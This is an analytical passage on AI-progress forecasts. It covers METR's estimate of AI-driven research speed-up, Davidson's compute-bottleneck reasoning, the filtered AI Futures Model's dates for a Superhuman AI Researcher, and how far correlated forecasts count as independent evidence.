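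The second step assumes that extra labour can compensate fairly well for a shortage of chips. Davidson's 2023 best guess was that it compensates less well (ρ = −0.5 in the formula for combining labour and compute). At that value, increasing research output 2 to 3 times would take 6 to 42 times as much labour. At ρ = −2, no amount of labour would be enough, because output could rise only 1.4-fold. If METR is right about the cause, the strongest versions of the compute bottleneck must be wrong. Someone confident in such a bottleneck could instead conclude that METR has overstated AI's contribution.

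Davidson separates two conclusions that people might draw from the report. In Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, the evidence strongly favours an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately favours progress continuing to accelerate afterwards on a fixed stock of chips. That acceleration depends on a loop with three stages:

- **From capability to research labour.** A moderate rise in the index recently produced a large increase in useful labour, so Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed.
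- **From labour to total research effort.** The roughly twofold speed-up happened without compute holding it back, which counts against the most extreme bottlenecks. Compute could still become limiting later, and some algorithms may show their value only in larger training runs.
- **From research effort to capability.** Some recent progress came from reinforcement learning making improvement easier, so a given effort yielded slightly more than expected.

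People who doubt that AI caused the speed-up need another explanation for it. Davidson points out that the less they credit the first stage, the more they should raise their estimate of the third. He thinks the loop may or may not produce lasting acceleration, but even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

### The forecast that gave it less than 4%

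Lifland and colleagues use METR's estimates to derive a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure (2^0.8 = 1.74). The same calculation for METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would give 1.2 to 2.4.

Less than three months earlier, fewer than 4% of the AI Futures Model's simulations had shown a speed-up this large in November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets. The estimate is also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February uplift had been one of the measures furthest behind that scenario. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz.

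The forecasters responded with several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the AI Futures Model. They kept the model's equations and parameter ranges but discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate.

| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
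| Research uplift gained per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |
| Davidson's toy model, if AI can accelerate progress without more chips | 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |

The date for research taste depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The date for uplift per ECI point is December if the staff's reports are accurate and July if AI provided no meaningful help a year ago.

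The filtered model gives the earliest date because the simulations that pass the filter usually have AI with high research taste already, typically matching a median researcher in September 2026. They also include further acceleration as AI automates more of the work, which brings the date forward. If the simulations must also show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moves later, because the speed-up then grows more slowly than in most of the simulations that match only the November figure.

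Filtering is a standard way to update a model, but it works poorly when the model may be wrong. Out of 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 400 would remain, and those would have unusual combinations of values. If the original model failed to predict the speed-up because of a faulty equation, every remaining simulation would still contain that equation. The simple extrapolations avoid this problem but mostly leave out further acceleration.

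The forecasters considered whether wrong parameters or wrong equations could explain the miss. Their preliminary analysis reached no strong conclusion, though one of their leading candidates concerns coding ability close to the level of an Automated Coder. The model's history suggests a related explanation, because in December 2025 the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would help before coding was fully automated, which is the period METR's finding covers.

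Alternatively, the model may have been right and METR's estimate too high. Suppose METR's evidence is ten times as likely with a true speed-up of at least 1.7 as with a smaller one. A forecaster who started at 4% would then move to only 29%, and would need evidence 24 times as likely to reach 50%. By accepting the estimate, the AI Futures Project in effect decided that it had been badly overconfident in giving 4%.

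All the group's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have revised their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration.

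### Simple and complex forecasting models

Research in other fields gives some reason to prefer simple models. In 2015, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers that compared simple forecasting methods with complex ones. In the 25 that reported figures, complexity increased forecast errors by 27% on average. The forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982 have had more mixed results. Simple statistical methods did well in the early rounds, but a method combining a neural network with a traditional formula won the 2018 round, and a machine learning method won the 2020 round, which used sales data from Walmart.

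Those competitions tested short-term forecasts on thousands of similar series. AI forecasters have only one history to work from, and they often predict years ahead or ask what would happen under a new policy. The competitions are therefore better evidence about how to predict next year's time horizon than about how to predict the effect of a pause.

The record of AI forecasts doesn't clearly favour either kind of model. Extrapolating the time-horizon trend failed when forecasters used the long-run slope and worked when they used the recent one. Cotra's model had many parts, but most of its error came from one growth rate. Astral Codex Ten credits the blogger nostalgebraist with pointing out that a seemingly complicated model can depend on one or two guesses. The model's detail did help afterwards, because Crox could find the faulty input and recalculate the date. The seven-month doubling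 trend also turned out to be too slow, but forecasters couldn't trace its error in the same way because a trend line has no separate inputs.

Cotra calculates that the uplift for all research labour is about 10. If that is even roughly right, the simple models missed the acceleration in the Anthropic finding too, because they used similar figures for current uplift and its growth. Kokotajlo's three-parameter formula started from a coding uplift of 2 in August and a doubling time of five months, which gives only 2.5 by November. METR's eight-parameter model allowed doubling times of 5 to 14 months, but reaching 10 from its starting range would have required AI's contribution to double every two to three months.

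### Six forecasts are not six tests

The record contains about six major forecasts: METR's trend, Cotra's two, Davidson's, *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model. Their errors are not independent. Davidson adopted Cotra's threshold, the AI Futures Model uses METR's horizons, and some people worked on several of the forecasts. Nikola Jurkovic, for example, co-wrote the *AI 2027* timelines forecast and contributed to the November capability update by Kinniment and colleagues.

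If n forecasts have equally variable errors, and each pair of errors has correlation r, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. For six forecasts with a correlation of 0.8, that is 6 / 5, or 1.2. Even with a correlation of 0.5 it is only 1.7. Several forecasts that were too slow may therefore reflect a single surprise, such as the rapid progress that followed reasoning models. They are weak evidence that the next forecast will also be too slow, and *AI 2027* erred in the other direction on most measures.

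One event that a model gave less than a 4% chance doesn't refute the model, since even a well-calibrated forecaster should see about one such event in every 25 predictions of that kind. The event is still evidence for any rival model that gave it a higher probability. If a rival gave it 40%, the event would multiply the odds in favour of that rival by at least ten.

The November forecasts will be even more closely linked, because most start from METR's estimate or other data about Anthropic. If the company's true acceleration was closer to 1.3 than to 2, many of the new dates will probably turn out to be too early.
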